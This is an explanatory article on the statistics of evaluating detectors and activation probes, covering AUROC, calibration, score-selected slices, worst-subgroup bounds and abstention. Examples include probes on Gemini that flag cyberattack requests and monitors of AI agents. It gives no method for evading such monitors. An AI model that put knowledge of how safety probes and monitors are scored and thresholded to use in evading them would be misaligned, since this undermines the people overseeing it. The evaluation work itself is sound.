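# Evaluating detectors and probes on their hardest inputs, and what the results certify

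## Detectors, scores and slices

A detector scores each input for the presence of some property, such as deception in a chatbot's answer or a tumour in a scan. Hospitals, forensic laboratories and AI companies act on these scores. A detector can do well on average over ordinary inputs and still fail badly in a few important cases, so evaluators often measure performance separately on a subset of inputs, called a slice. They tend to choose the slice that is hardest for the detector. How trustworthy the result is depends on how they chose the slice and how many inputs it contains.

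### From an input to a decision

Some detectors work on a text or image directly. Others are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each of its layers, a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products, averages the sums over all tokens and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the score is

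s = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n + b )

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts w and b so that scores come out near 1 for labelled examples with the property and near 0 for the rest.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model already computes while processing a prompt, so they add very little to the cost of running it. Checking every prompt with a second language model of similar ability could double that cost.

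A threshold τ turns a score s into a decision. The system raises an alarm when s is greater than τ, and the alarm may block an answer or call in a human reviewer. According to course notes from EPFL, the right threshold depends on the application. A low one makes sense in a screening test, for example, when a missed case may be far worse than a false alarm.

### One table of counts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 have the property (the positives) and 900 do not (the negatives). To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the detector gives only four different scores.

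| Score | Positives | Negatives | All inputs | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 63 | 7 | 70 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 9 | 81 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 792 | 800 | 1% |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

With the threshold at 0.3, the inputs in the top two rows set off alarms. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of positives that the detector catches, is 83 out of 100, or 83%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives that set off an alarm, is 27 out of 900, or 3%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the FPR to 0.8% and the TPR to 63%, while lowering it to 0.05 raises the FPR to 12% and the TPR to 92%. An operator who can tolerate a fixed FPR will want to know the TPR at that rate, which is 83% at an FPR of 3%.

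Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is less informative because it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. It is 95.6% at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.7, although the detector misses twenty more positives and raises twenty fewer false alarms at the higher threshold. A detector that never raised an alarm would still be 90% accurate.

The AUROC summarises all thresholds at once. Its name comes from the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. It also equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half:

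AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

The table's 100 positives and 900 negatives form 90,000 pairs. A positive with a score of 0.90 outranks 893 negatives and ties with 7, which gives it 896.5 points because each tie counts as half a point. Adding the points for all 100 positives gives 63 × 896.5 + 20 × 883 + 9 × 832.5 + 8 × 396 = 84,800. Dividing by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

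AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require agreeing on a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, objects that operators deploy a score with a particular threshold, while AUROC averages over many thresholds that would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the standard example that it should rain on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The detector in the table is perfectly calibrated, since the first column matches the last. Calibration and AUROC measure different things. Squaring every score would keep the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but the detector would no longer be calibrated, since the top row would have a score of 0.81 and 90% positives.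 A detector that gave all 1,000 inputs a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, since 10% of them are positive, but would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Confidence is the probability that the detector's score s gives to the likelier answer, which is the larger of s and 1 − s. A low score can therefore mean high confidence. For example, the 800 inputs in the bottom row have a confidence of 0.99. Confidence is lowest in the row with score 0.50, where neither answer is right more than half the time. When scores are not probabilities, evaluators often measure confidence by the score's distance from the threshold.

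### What an average leaves out

Imagine a different detector that is 98% accurate on 1,000 messages and only 60% accurate on a slice of 50, say the messages about hospital equipment. It makes 20 errors in all. Since 40% of 50 is also 20, every one of them falls in the slice. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by size:

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 60% = 98%

If the detector had been wrong on all fifty hospital messages, the overall figure would still be 95%. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example with 100 data points, in which a system that is right on all 90 members of one group and wrong on all 10 members of another is 90% accurate. Averages of signed quantities can mislead even more, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic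 Research* (2026) points out that a simulated sample of people can therefore match a population's mean while being wrong about every subgroup.

The weights in such an average are group sizes, which need not be proportional to the harm that an error in each group would do. One remedy is to choose weights that reflect that harm. For their cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless questions about security. This makes the value judgement explicit, but the result is still an average, so poor performance on a small group within any of those categories may barely affect it.

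The same is true of accuracy within a slice. Suppose 25 of the 50 hospital messages are attacks, and the detector catches 5 of them and raises no false alarms. Its accuracy on the slice is 60% (30 of 50), and its TPR is 20%. A detector that caught all 25 attacks but raised 20 false alarms would also be 60% accurate. For a hospital, the 20 attacks the first detector misses are a security failure, while the second detector's 20 false alarms are mostly a nuisance.

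### Three ways to choose a slice

A fixed slice is a set of inputs that the evaluator defines by their properties before seeing any results, such as all messages about hospital equipment or all messages longer than 10,000 tokens. The "hard negatives" in Kramár and colleagues' evaluation are another example. They are harmless requests, collected by security experts, that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends deriving the groups from the decision at stake, before validation starts.

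A searched slice comes out of the evaluation results themselves. An analyst reads through a detector's mistakes, notices that many involve messages in which somebody quotes an email, and reports the error rate on messages with quoted email. Software can do this too. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, describe a family of slice discovery methods, which look for groups of inputs on which a model fails systematically despite a strong average. *CB-SLICE* itself clusters the misclassified inputs by the concepts that the model got wrong and attaches those concepts as an explanation. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) states the target formally. A subset S is an error slice if

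E[loss | input in S] > E[loss] + ε

for a chosen margin ε. The hospital messages, with an error rate of 40% against 2% overall, would meet this condition for any margin below 38 percentage points.

The condition is about true error rates, but a search can only estimate them from a sample. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, therefore treat statistical inference about groups named in advance separately from inference about groups found in the data. Finding a group and estimating its error rate on the same data creates selection bias, especially in small groups, which are easy to find by chance. A slice found by search can still lead to firm evidence if the analyst writes down the rule that defines it ("messages with quoted email") and then collects new inputs, because the slice is fixed before it is tested on them. Barocas and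 colleagues similarly distinguish exploratory evaluations, which suggest where to look, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis.

A score-selected slice is a set of inputs chosen by a model's outputs. The usual example is a score band, which contains all inputs whose scores lie between two limits. In the table, the 40 inputs with score 0.50 make up the band from 0.4 to 0.6. Bands also occur in working systems. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute classifies the inputs with very low or very high scores and passes the rest to a detector that uses more, so the second detector receives only a score-selected slice. The outputs can also come from a model other than the detector under evaluation, as when a benchmark designer keeps only the questions that an earlier model answered wrongly.

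Fixing the limits of a score band in advance prevents the evaluator from searching for a band where the detector performs badly. But the band is still not a fixed slice, because the detector's scores determine which inputs fall in it. Selecting inputs by score changes what metrics such as AUROC can show, even for a detector without flaws.

### Four meanings of "hard"

Evaluators call inputs "hard" in at least four senses. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) complain that language-processing researchers often conflate such senses, for instance by using a model's uncertainty as a proxy for disagreement among people.

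An input may count as hard because the detector's confidence on it is low. Computing that confidence requires no label, so a running system can do it for every input as it arrives.

An input may also be hard because it belongs to a group with a high true error rate. Measuring this rate requires labels and many inputs, since a detector with a fixed threshold is either right or wrong on any single input. Calibration links this sense of hardness to the previous one. Among inputs where a calibrated detector has a confidence of 0.9, its more likely answer is wrong on a tenth. This holds on average across all inputs at that confidence, and many errors can still occur where confidence is high. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector in the table makes 44 errors. Twenty are in the low-confidence row, and eight are positives that it missed with a confidence of 0.99.

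An input can be hard in a third sense, which is that human labellers disagree about it. Mickus and colleagues measure disagreement as one minus the share of labellers who chose the most popular label, so a split of six to four gives 0.4. A detector's "error" on such an input may only be a disagreement with a narrow majority. Pavlovic describes an alternative, which is to compare the detector's score with the votes themselves rather than with the majority label. By that standard, a score of 0.6 is exactly right when six of ten labellers see deception.

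Finally, an input may be counted as hard because other models fail on it. Mickus and colleagues measure difficulty as the share of models in a pool that miss the reference label. That share depends on which models are in the pool, and models with similar training may all fail on inputs that a differently built detector would get right. It also rises when the reference label is wrong, because good models then disagree with the label.

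One input can be hard in some of these senses and easy in others. For example, ten out of ten labellers might consider a sarcastic reply honest, while every model in a pool flags it as deceptive and the detector does too, with a score of 0.99. The reply is easy for people and hard for the pool, and a slice of low-confidence inputs would leave it out because the detector gives its wrong answer with high confidence. The experts only predicted that their "hard negatives" would be hard, so whether a particular detector makes more errors on them has to be measured.

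### What a certificate must name

To certify is to support a claim about a named population and metric with a stated probability of being wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, give a form that suits detectors. Let R be the true error rate of a detector after somebody has used a sample of labelled inputs to set its threshold. The guarantee is

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the user chooses the tolerated error α and the failure probability δ beforehand. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, someone who repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples would end up with a true error rate above 5% at most one time in ten. The 10% refers to the luck of the sample. It is not the chance that the detector misjudges the next input.

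A usable certificate names four things: the population, the metric, the selection rule and the probability of error δ.

The population is easy to leave vague. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, which is more uncertain. Naming the population includes naming its unit. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) makes this point about recordings that analysts cut into overlapping segments, where a claim about unseen people must be based on the number of people rather than the number of segments. The choice of unit can drastically change a false-alarm rate. In Gao's example, a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm during an AI agent's task, each with a probability of 5%. The chance of at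 least one false alarm per harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The metric must be the one the user cares about, measured on the group they care about. A guarantee for the whole population does not carry over to each group within it. The detector that fails on hospital messages could be correctly certified as having an overall error rate of at most 3%, even with an error rate of 40% on those messages. Protecting every group requires a separate condition, that the highest group error rate stay below α, and enough data in each group to check it.

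The selection rule covers every choice made using the data, including the threshold and the slice. Angelopoulos and colleagues test all the candidate thresholds and correct for the number of candidates. In the simplest version, with 20 candidates and δ = 10%, each candidate must pass at the 0.5% level, and the user may then choose any that pass. A certificate for a slice found by searching needs a comparable correction or fresh data.

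Certificates also go out of date. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), a paper on audits that use artificially generated inputs, ties each certificate to one generator, one model and one evaluation rule, so changing any of them requires a new certificate. Applying the claim to real inputs requires a separate bound on how much generated and real inputs differ. If no event's probability differs between the two by more than τ (here a distance, no longer a threshold), the error rate can differ by at most τ. With a certified error rate of 5% on generated inputs and a τ of 10%, the error rate on real inputs could be up to 15%.

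## What follows mathematically when a slice is cut by the detector's own score

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among inputs with score s, a share s has the property. Suppose also that its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even though its probabilities are correct, the detector will look poor on any slice of middling scores, and we can calculate how poor.

### A flawless detector in a score band

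With a threshold of 0.5, the detector's decision on an input with score s is correct with probability max(s, 1 − s), which equals 0.5 + |s − 0.5|. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they lie 0.25 from 0.5 on average, so the detector's accuracy is 0.75.

Its AUROC also follows without any labelled data. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, a paper motivated by models of loan default, computes an "implied" AUROC from just two ingredients, the distribution of the scores and the probability of a positive at each score. Together they determine how the scores of positives and negatives are distributed. For the detector above, the positives have density 2s and the negatives 2(1 − s). A positive with score s outranks a share 2s − s² of the negatives, and averaging over the positives gives

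AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2s(2s − s²) ds = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.833

A second route to the same number works for bands too. Draw two inputs at random, with scores s and s′, where s is the higher. The probability that the higher-scoring input is positive and the other negative is s(1 − s′), and the probability of the reverse is s′(1 − s). The difference between the two is s − s′. Since the inputs have opposite labels with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positives, every calibrated detector satisfies

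AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4p(1 − p))

where D is the average distance between two randomly drawn scores. Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart. On the full range D is 1/3 and p is 1/2, which gives 5/6 again. In the band from 0.5 − h to 0.5 + h, D is 2h/3 and p is still 1/2, while the average distance from 0.5 is h/2. Hence

accuracy in the band = 0.5 + h/2
AUROC in the band = 0.5 + 2h/3

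The same formulas, with p set to the middle of the band, cover bands that are not centred on 0.5.

| Scores in the slice | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.567 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.675 |

This detector would do barely better than a coin flip if tested only on inputs it scores from 0.4 to 0.6. About half of the inputs with scores near 0.5 are positive, so this result doesn't indicate a defect.

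AUROC can be low even on a slice where the detector is confident. In the last row of the table, where scores fall between 0.9 and 1, the detector is right 95% of the time, but its AUROC is only 0.675. AUROC measures how well the scores rank positives above negatives, and scores in a narrow band differ too little to do this well.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the even spread of scores, which only simplifies the arithmetic. In the band from 0.4 to 0.6, no calibrated detector has a confidence above 0.6, so none can have an accuracy above 0.6. The AUROC can't exceed 0.6 either, and it reaches 0.6 only if half of the band's inputs score exactly 0.4 and half exactly 0.6. At the other extreme, the detector with only four possible scores gives all 40 inputs in this band a score of 0.50, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, compared with 0.94 overall.

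van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, checked by simulation how a perfect risk score performs in medicine. Each run gave 100,000 imaginary patients a risk and then drew their outcomes with exactly that probability. The AUROC was 0.83 when the risks were evenly spread and 0.93 when they clustered near 0 and 1, but only 0.67 when they followed a bell curve. Researchers commonly rate a value of 0.67 as poor to fair.

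### What a departure from the prediction reveals

An evaluator can test the predicted accuracy. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) points out that a perfectly calibrated classifier has no calibration loss on any interval of scores.

By the criterion in *Threshold Choice Methods*, a detector is miscalibrated if its true accuracy in any band differs from its average confidence there. If the detector above had a true accuracy of 0.50 on inputs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, its scores there would be overconfident. If its true accuracy there were 0.70, it would still be miscalibrated, because its scores would be underconfident.

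Chance can also produce a gap. With 1,000 inputs in the band, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance would rarely produce a result of 50% when 55% was expected. With 100 inputs, the standard error is about 5 points, and chance could easily produce the same result.

Agreement with the predicted accuracy is weaker evidence about calibration than disagreement, because a miscalibrated detector can also match the prediction. Suppose a slice has equal numbers of inputs scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 0.6, and that 65% of the lower half and 75% of the upper half are positive. The detector is right on 35% of the lower half and 75% of the upper half, which averages to the predicted 55%. But 70% of the slice is positive, while the scores average 0.5. An evaluator should therefore also compare the share of positives with the average score,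 preferably in several narrow bands.

van Dalen draws a stronger conclusion from the simulations, which is that a tool whose AUROC exceeds the value for a perfect score must be increasingly inaccurate. This holds only if the distribution of risks cannot change. Suppose a new blood test splits 100 patients with a 25% risk into 50 with a 5% risk and 50 with a 45% risk. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, and the new ones have a higher AUROC. The ceiling depends on the information that goes into the score, so another detector with different information may do well exactly where the first is uncertain.

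### Two equally good detectors

Suppose two detectors read the same inputs, half of which are positive. Each detector's raw scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and on 1.5 for positives. The difference between a random positive and a random negative then has mean 1.5 and standard deviation √2, so both detectors have

AUROC = Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.856

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the label: once the label is known, one detector's score gives no clue to the other's.

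The slice contains only the inputs to which the first detector, after calibration, gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, which are 16% of the total. Selecting inputs by the first detector's score does not change the distribution of the second detector's scores among positives or among negatives, so the second detector's AUROC stays the same.

| Slice | AUROC of first detector | AUROC of second detector |
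|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| First detector between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.856 |
| Second detector between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.856 | 0.567 |

The middle row alone would suggest that the second detector is much better on hard cases, and the bottom row alone would support the opposite conclusion equally well. Narrowing either band moves the AUROC of the detector that defines it towards 0.5 and leaves the other detector's AUROC at 0.856.

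Even a much worse detector can win such a comparison. If the second detector's bell curves were only 0.5 apart, its AUROC would be 0.638 on all inputs. It would still beat the first detector's 0.567 on the inputs where the first is uncertain.

The middle row does show that the second detector has information the first lacks. Adding the two scores gives a combined detector with an AUROC of 0.933. When the first detector is paired with the weaker one instead, the best weighted sum reaches only 0.868, a small gain over 0.856. The second stage of a cascade needs added information, but that information is not a reason to replace the first detector with the second.

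These numbers depend heavily on the two detectors' scores being independent among inputs with the same label. Detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so their scores are correlated among those inputs. If both detectors have an overall AUROC of 0.856, the second detector's AUROC in a very narrow band of the first's scores is 0.73 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.64 with a correlation of 0.8. The result in the band depends on how much the two detectors' errors overlap as well as on how good the second one is. Benchmarks that keep only the questions other models fail have the same problem.

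Cutting by both scores at once also fails to show which detector is better. If an evaluator keeps the inputs where the sum of the two scores is near the midpoint between the classes, both detectors fall towards 0.5, because the sum contains all the information that either score carries about the label. To find the better detector, the evaluator has to compare them on all inputs or on a slice chosen without using either score.

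A version of this problem arises in medicine, where doctors often want to know whether a new marker helps patients whom an existing model rates as intermediate risk. A common measure is the net reclassification improvement (NRI). Among people who later have the disease, it takes the share whom the new model moves to a higher risk category minus the share it moves to a lower one. Among people who stay healthy, it takes the share moved lower minus the share moved higher, and the NRI is the sum of the two differences. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, warns that the NRI within the intermediate group can be large and statistically significant even when the new model only moves people between risk categories at random.

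Suppose the old model is calibrated and the intermediate group has risks spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. Of the people who later fall ill, 65% are in the upper half of that range. Suppose random noise then moves a fifth of the upper half above the top limit and a fifth of the lower half below the bottom one. Of those who fall ill, 13% move up and 7% move down, a net gain of 6 points. Of those who stay healthy, 13% move down and 7% move up, which is also a net gain of 6 points, so noise alone produces an NRI of 0.12. People entering the group from above and below would offset this, but the analysis leaves them out.

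Paynter and Cook (2013), in *A Bias-Corrected Net Reclassification Improvement for Clinical Subgroups*, calculated the value expected when the new predictor adds nothing and subtracted it from the observed estimate. In their simulations, the corrected estimate averaged zero for useless predictors. The correction requires data from the full range of risk, so a study that recruited only intermediate-risk patients could not use it.

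*Integration of lipidomic and polygenic risk scores* tests a heart-disease score that adds blood fats and genetic data to an existing model. It reports a net reclassification improvement (NRI) of 0.080 overall and 0.305 among people at intermediate risk. The new data may well be most useful in that group, but without a correction, selecting the group would by itself be expected to produce some of the difference.

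### Pooled AUROC and AUROC within slices

A detector's AUROC on all inputs can be quite different from its AUROC within every slice, because it also counts pairs whose positive and negative come from different slices. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, write this out for software that draws boxes around objects in photographs. Their score should be high when a box contains a kind of object the software was trained to recognise, and low when it contains any other kind. They group the boxes by size and by whether the box touches the edge of the image.

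Let f_g be the share of familiar boxes that belong to group g, and u_h the share of unfamiliar boxes that belong to group h. Let A_gh be the probability that a familiar box from g scores above an unfamiliar box from h. Then

pooled AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h f_g u_h A_gh
AUROC within groups = Σ_h u_h A_hh

The two differ only through pairs from different groups. In an example that Lee and colleagues work through, half of the boxes are small and half are large. The score is the negative of a distance, which has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 10 for familiar small boxes and 12 for unfamiliar small ones, 0 for familiar large boxes and 2 for unfamiliar large ones. Within each size the AUROC is 0.921. Across sizes, a familiar large box practically always outscores an unfamiliar small one, and a familiar small box practically never outscores an unfamiliar large one. The pooled AUROC is therefore

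(0.921 + 0.921 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.711

Real images can show a gap about as large. On PASCAL-VOC, a standard collection of photographs, Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.918 by ranking each box only against familiar boxes of similar size. More than 80% of the pairs on that benchmark combine boxes from different size groups. Ranking by size also made the false-alarm rate more even across groups. A single threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar boxes flagged between 0.05% and 20.1% of them, depending on the group. With separate rankings, the range was 2.5% to 6.3%.

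The gap can also go the other way. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the full method lowered the AUROC of a different object detector from 0.958 to 0.944. Only 2.7% of the familiar boxes there touch the edge of the image, compared with about a third of the unfamiliar ones. Boxes at the edge tend to get low scores whatever they contain, which raises the pooled AUROC. That advantage might disappear in use, because the familiar and unfamiliar objects in this benchmark come from different collections of images.

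A pooled AUROC can exceed the AUROC within every slice, and slicing by score is an extreme case. When the flawless detector's scores are divided into five bands of width 0.2, its AUROC is 0.567 in the middle band, 0.579 in each of the two next to it and 0.685 in each of the outer two, compared with 0.833 pooled. 14% of positive–negative pairs fall within a single band. In the other 86%, the positive is in the higher band 87% of the time, and those pairs account for most of the pooled AUROC.

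The pooled AUROC is the right figure for an operator who applies one threshold to every input, because it measures how well the detector ranks inputs across groups. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each group can rely on the within-group AUROC.

### A slice that bounds every large subgroup

The error rate on a hardest slice does certify something about other groups when the slice consists of the inputs with the highest true conditional error. This is the true error rate among inputs that share certain attributes, such as topic, length and language. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) builds an evaluation method on this fact.

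Let e(z) be the true error rate among inputs with attributes z, and let T be the fraction a of the population with the highest e(z). The claim is that no subgroup defined by these attributes has a higher error rate than T if it contains at least a fraction a of the population.

To prove it, take any such subgroup G. Let w(z) be the share of G with attributes z divided by the share of the whole population with those attributes. Because G contains at least a fraction a of the population, w(z) is never more than 1/a. Let t(z) be the same ratio for T, which is 1/a inside T and 0 outside it. Finally, let q be the lowest error rate in T. Both ratios average 1 over the population, so subtracting the constant q from e(z) changes nothing in the difference:

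error(T) − error(G) = E[(t(z) − w(z)) · (e(z) − q)]

Inside T, t(z) is at least w(z) and e(z) is at least q, so the product is nonnegative. Outside T, t(z) is 0 and e(z) is at most q, so neither factor is positive and the product is again nonnegative. Its average is therefore nonnegative, which proves the claim. If many inputs tie at q, T can include just enough of them to make up the fraction a, and the argument still works.

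For example, suppose a detector makes these errors on a population of 1,000 messages:

| Messages | Number | Errors | True error rate | Detector's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing two languages | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.9 |
| Very short | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.6 |
| All others | 800 | 10 | 1.25% | 0.9 |

The worst tenth of the messages has an error rate of 80%. The worst fifth contains 120 errors in 200 messages, so no group that can be defined by these three categories and includes at least a fifth of the messages has an error rate above 60%. For groups of at least half the messages, the limit is about 25%. Li and colleagues also do the calculation in reverse, fixing the highest acceptable loss and reporting the smallest group size for which the guarantee holds, which they call a certificate of robustness.

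The choice of attributes determines what the guarantee covers. With only the three categories above, it doesn't cover messages from a particular city unless the error rate within each category is the same there as elsewhere. But if the attributes are detailed enough to identify each message and its label, every conditional error is either 0 or 1. The worst tenth can then consist entirely of the detector's 130 mistakes, and the bound rises to a useless 100%.

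The bound is also limited to averages of a loss over inputs. It covers error rates, including the rate of missed positives if the population is restricted to positives. AUROC compares pairs of inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Why low confidence cannot stand in for true error

An evaluator who doesn't know the true error rates might sort by the detector's confidence instead, but this can miss the worst tenth of messages. In the example, the least confident tenth is the very short messages, which have an error rate of 40%. The messages that mix two languages have an error rate of 80%, and none of them is in that slice. An evaluator who treated the slice as the worst tenth would wrongly conclude that no group of 100 or more messages has an error rate above 40%.

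A calibrated detector can still be confidently wrong on a group of inputs. The detector here is calibrated, since it is wrong on 40% of the messages where its confidence is 0.6 and on 90 of the 900 where its confidence is 0.9. But 80 of those 90 errors fall in one group, and the confidence does not separate that group from the rest. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that a calibrated score equals the true probability for every input if it also ranks the inputs as well as possible. A calibrated detector with an imperfect ranking may therefore have groups like this one.

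The problem can be worse when a detector is not calibrated. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) found in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* that a detector of fake user profiles was confidently wrong on the attacks where its AUROC had fallen to chance.

The low-confidence slice does give a lower bound on the worst group's error rate. It contains a tenth of the messages, so the worst group of that size must have an error rate of at least 40%. A slice chosen by any other stand-in for true error gives the same kind of bound, so a high error rate on it proves that a bad group exists, but a low one does not rule out a worse group elsewhere.

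Turning the result into an upper limit requires a good estimate of e(z), which nobody observes directly, so Li and colleagues split the labelled data. They train a model on one part to predict the detector's loss from the attributes. On the other part, they select the fraction a with the highest predicted loss and use the actual losses there to correct the prediction. They then swap the parts and average the results.

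Errors in predicting the loss affect the bound more when groups are small. If the estimate of e(z) is off by one percentage point on average, the bound can be off by up to 1/a points, which is 10 points for groups that make up a tenth of the data and 20 for groups that make up a twentieth. The theoretical guarantees of Li and colleagues contain the same factor of 1/a.

They tried the method on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between people. Models that predict the dose had an estimated loss on the worst 5% of patients as much as six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well on those patients as three alternatives, including two more complex ones, so using the simpler model did not make predictions worse for small groups.

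A test on satellite images checked whether such estimates predict performance on later data. Four models classified land use in images from before 2014 with similar accuracy, between 59% and 61%. One model had the lowest average loss, but another had the lowest estimated loss on the worst subgroups. The second model was based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, the region where all four did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%. The worst-subgroup estimate had therefore identified the best model for the later images without using any of them. This is encouraging, but it is a single choice among four models, and earlier work had already found CLIP models unusually robust.

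## Guarantees for detectors that may abstain

A calibrated detector is unreliable on inputs it scores near 0.5, but its users don't have to act on those scores. With selective prediction, the detector answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, often passing the input to a person. The answered inputs are also a slice selected by score, but they are selected because they look easy rather than hard. An evaluator can certify an upper bound on the error rate in that slice if the calculation accounts for how the threshold was chosen.

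### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of badly printed characters as a decision problem. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the best rule for rejecting a character. Suppose that abstaining costs ε. For an input x, let r(x) be the expected cost of the best available answer:

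r(x) = the minimum over answers a of Σ P(y | x) · cost(a, y), summed over the possible labels y

Chow's rule is to answer when r(x) is below ε and to abstain when it is above.

The calibrated detector from the first section gives 70 inputs a score of 0.90, 40 a score of 0.50, 90 a score of 0.10 and 800 a score of 0.01. If every error has a loss of 1, the best answers at these scores have expected losses of 0.10, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.01. If each abstention has a loss of 0.2, the detector should abstain on the 40 inputs with score 0.50. It then makes 24 errors, for a total loss of 24 + 40 × 0.2 = 32. Answering everything would give a total loss of 44.

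The rule doesn't always reject the least confident answers first. Suppose a missed positive has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. At a score of 0.10, the expected loss is 1 without an alarm and 0.9 with one. At a score of 0.50, the expected loss with an alarm is 0.5. The detector should therefore abstain at 0.10 before it abstains at 0.50, even though it is more confident at 0.10.

Chow's rule requires the true probability of each label, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that it is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, a rule based on the detector's confidence would reject only the 100 very short messages, leaving 90 errors in 900 answers. A rule based on the true error rates would also reject the 100 messages that mix two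 languages, where the detector is confident but usually wrong, leaving 10 errors in 800 answers.

Operators often can't say how bad an abstention is relative to an error. They may instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or set a minimum number of answers and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of strategy is optimal for both of these problems and for the one with a fixed penalty for abstaining. The detector answers every input with r(x) below a cutoff and, if necessary, a random share of those exactly at the cutoff. In the example where all errors count equally, a detector that must answer 90% of the inputs would answer all 800 with a risk of 1% and a random 100 of the 160 with a risk of 10%. It would make about 18 errors in 900 answers, or 2%. With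 a maximum error rate of 2%, it would also answer 90% of the inputs.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector answers, and selective risk is its error rate on them:

selective risk = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered)

Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk-coverage trade-off, and a plot of selective risk against coverage is a risk-coverage curve. The detector with four scores has three points on its curve:

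| Scores answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 8 | 1.0% |
| 0.01, 0.10 and 0.90 | 96% | 24 | 2.5% |
| All | 100% | 44 | 4.4% |

For the flawless detector with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the curve is a straight line. At coverage c, the scores of the answered inputs are on average 0.5 − c/4 away from 0.5, so the selective risk is c/4. The risk is 25% when the detector answers everything and 10% when it answers only the most confident 40%.

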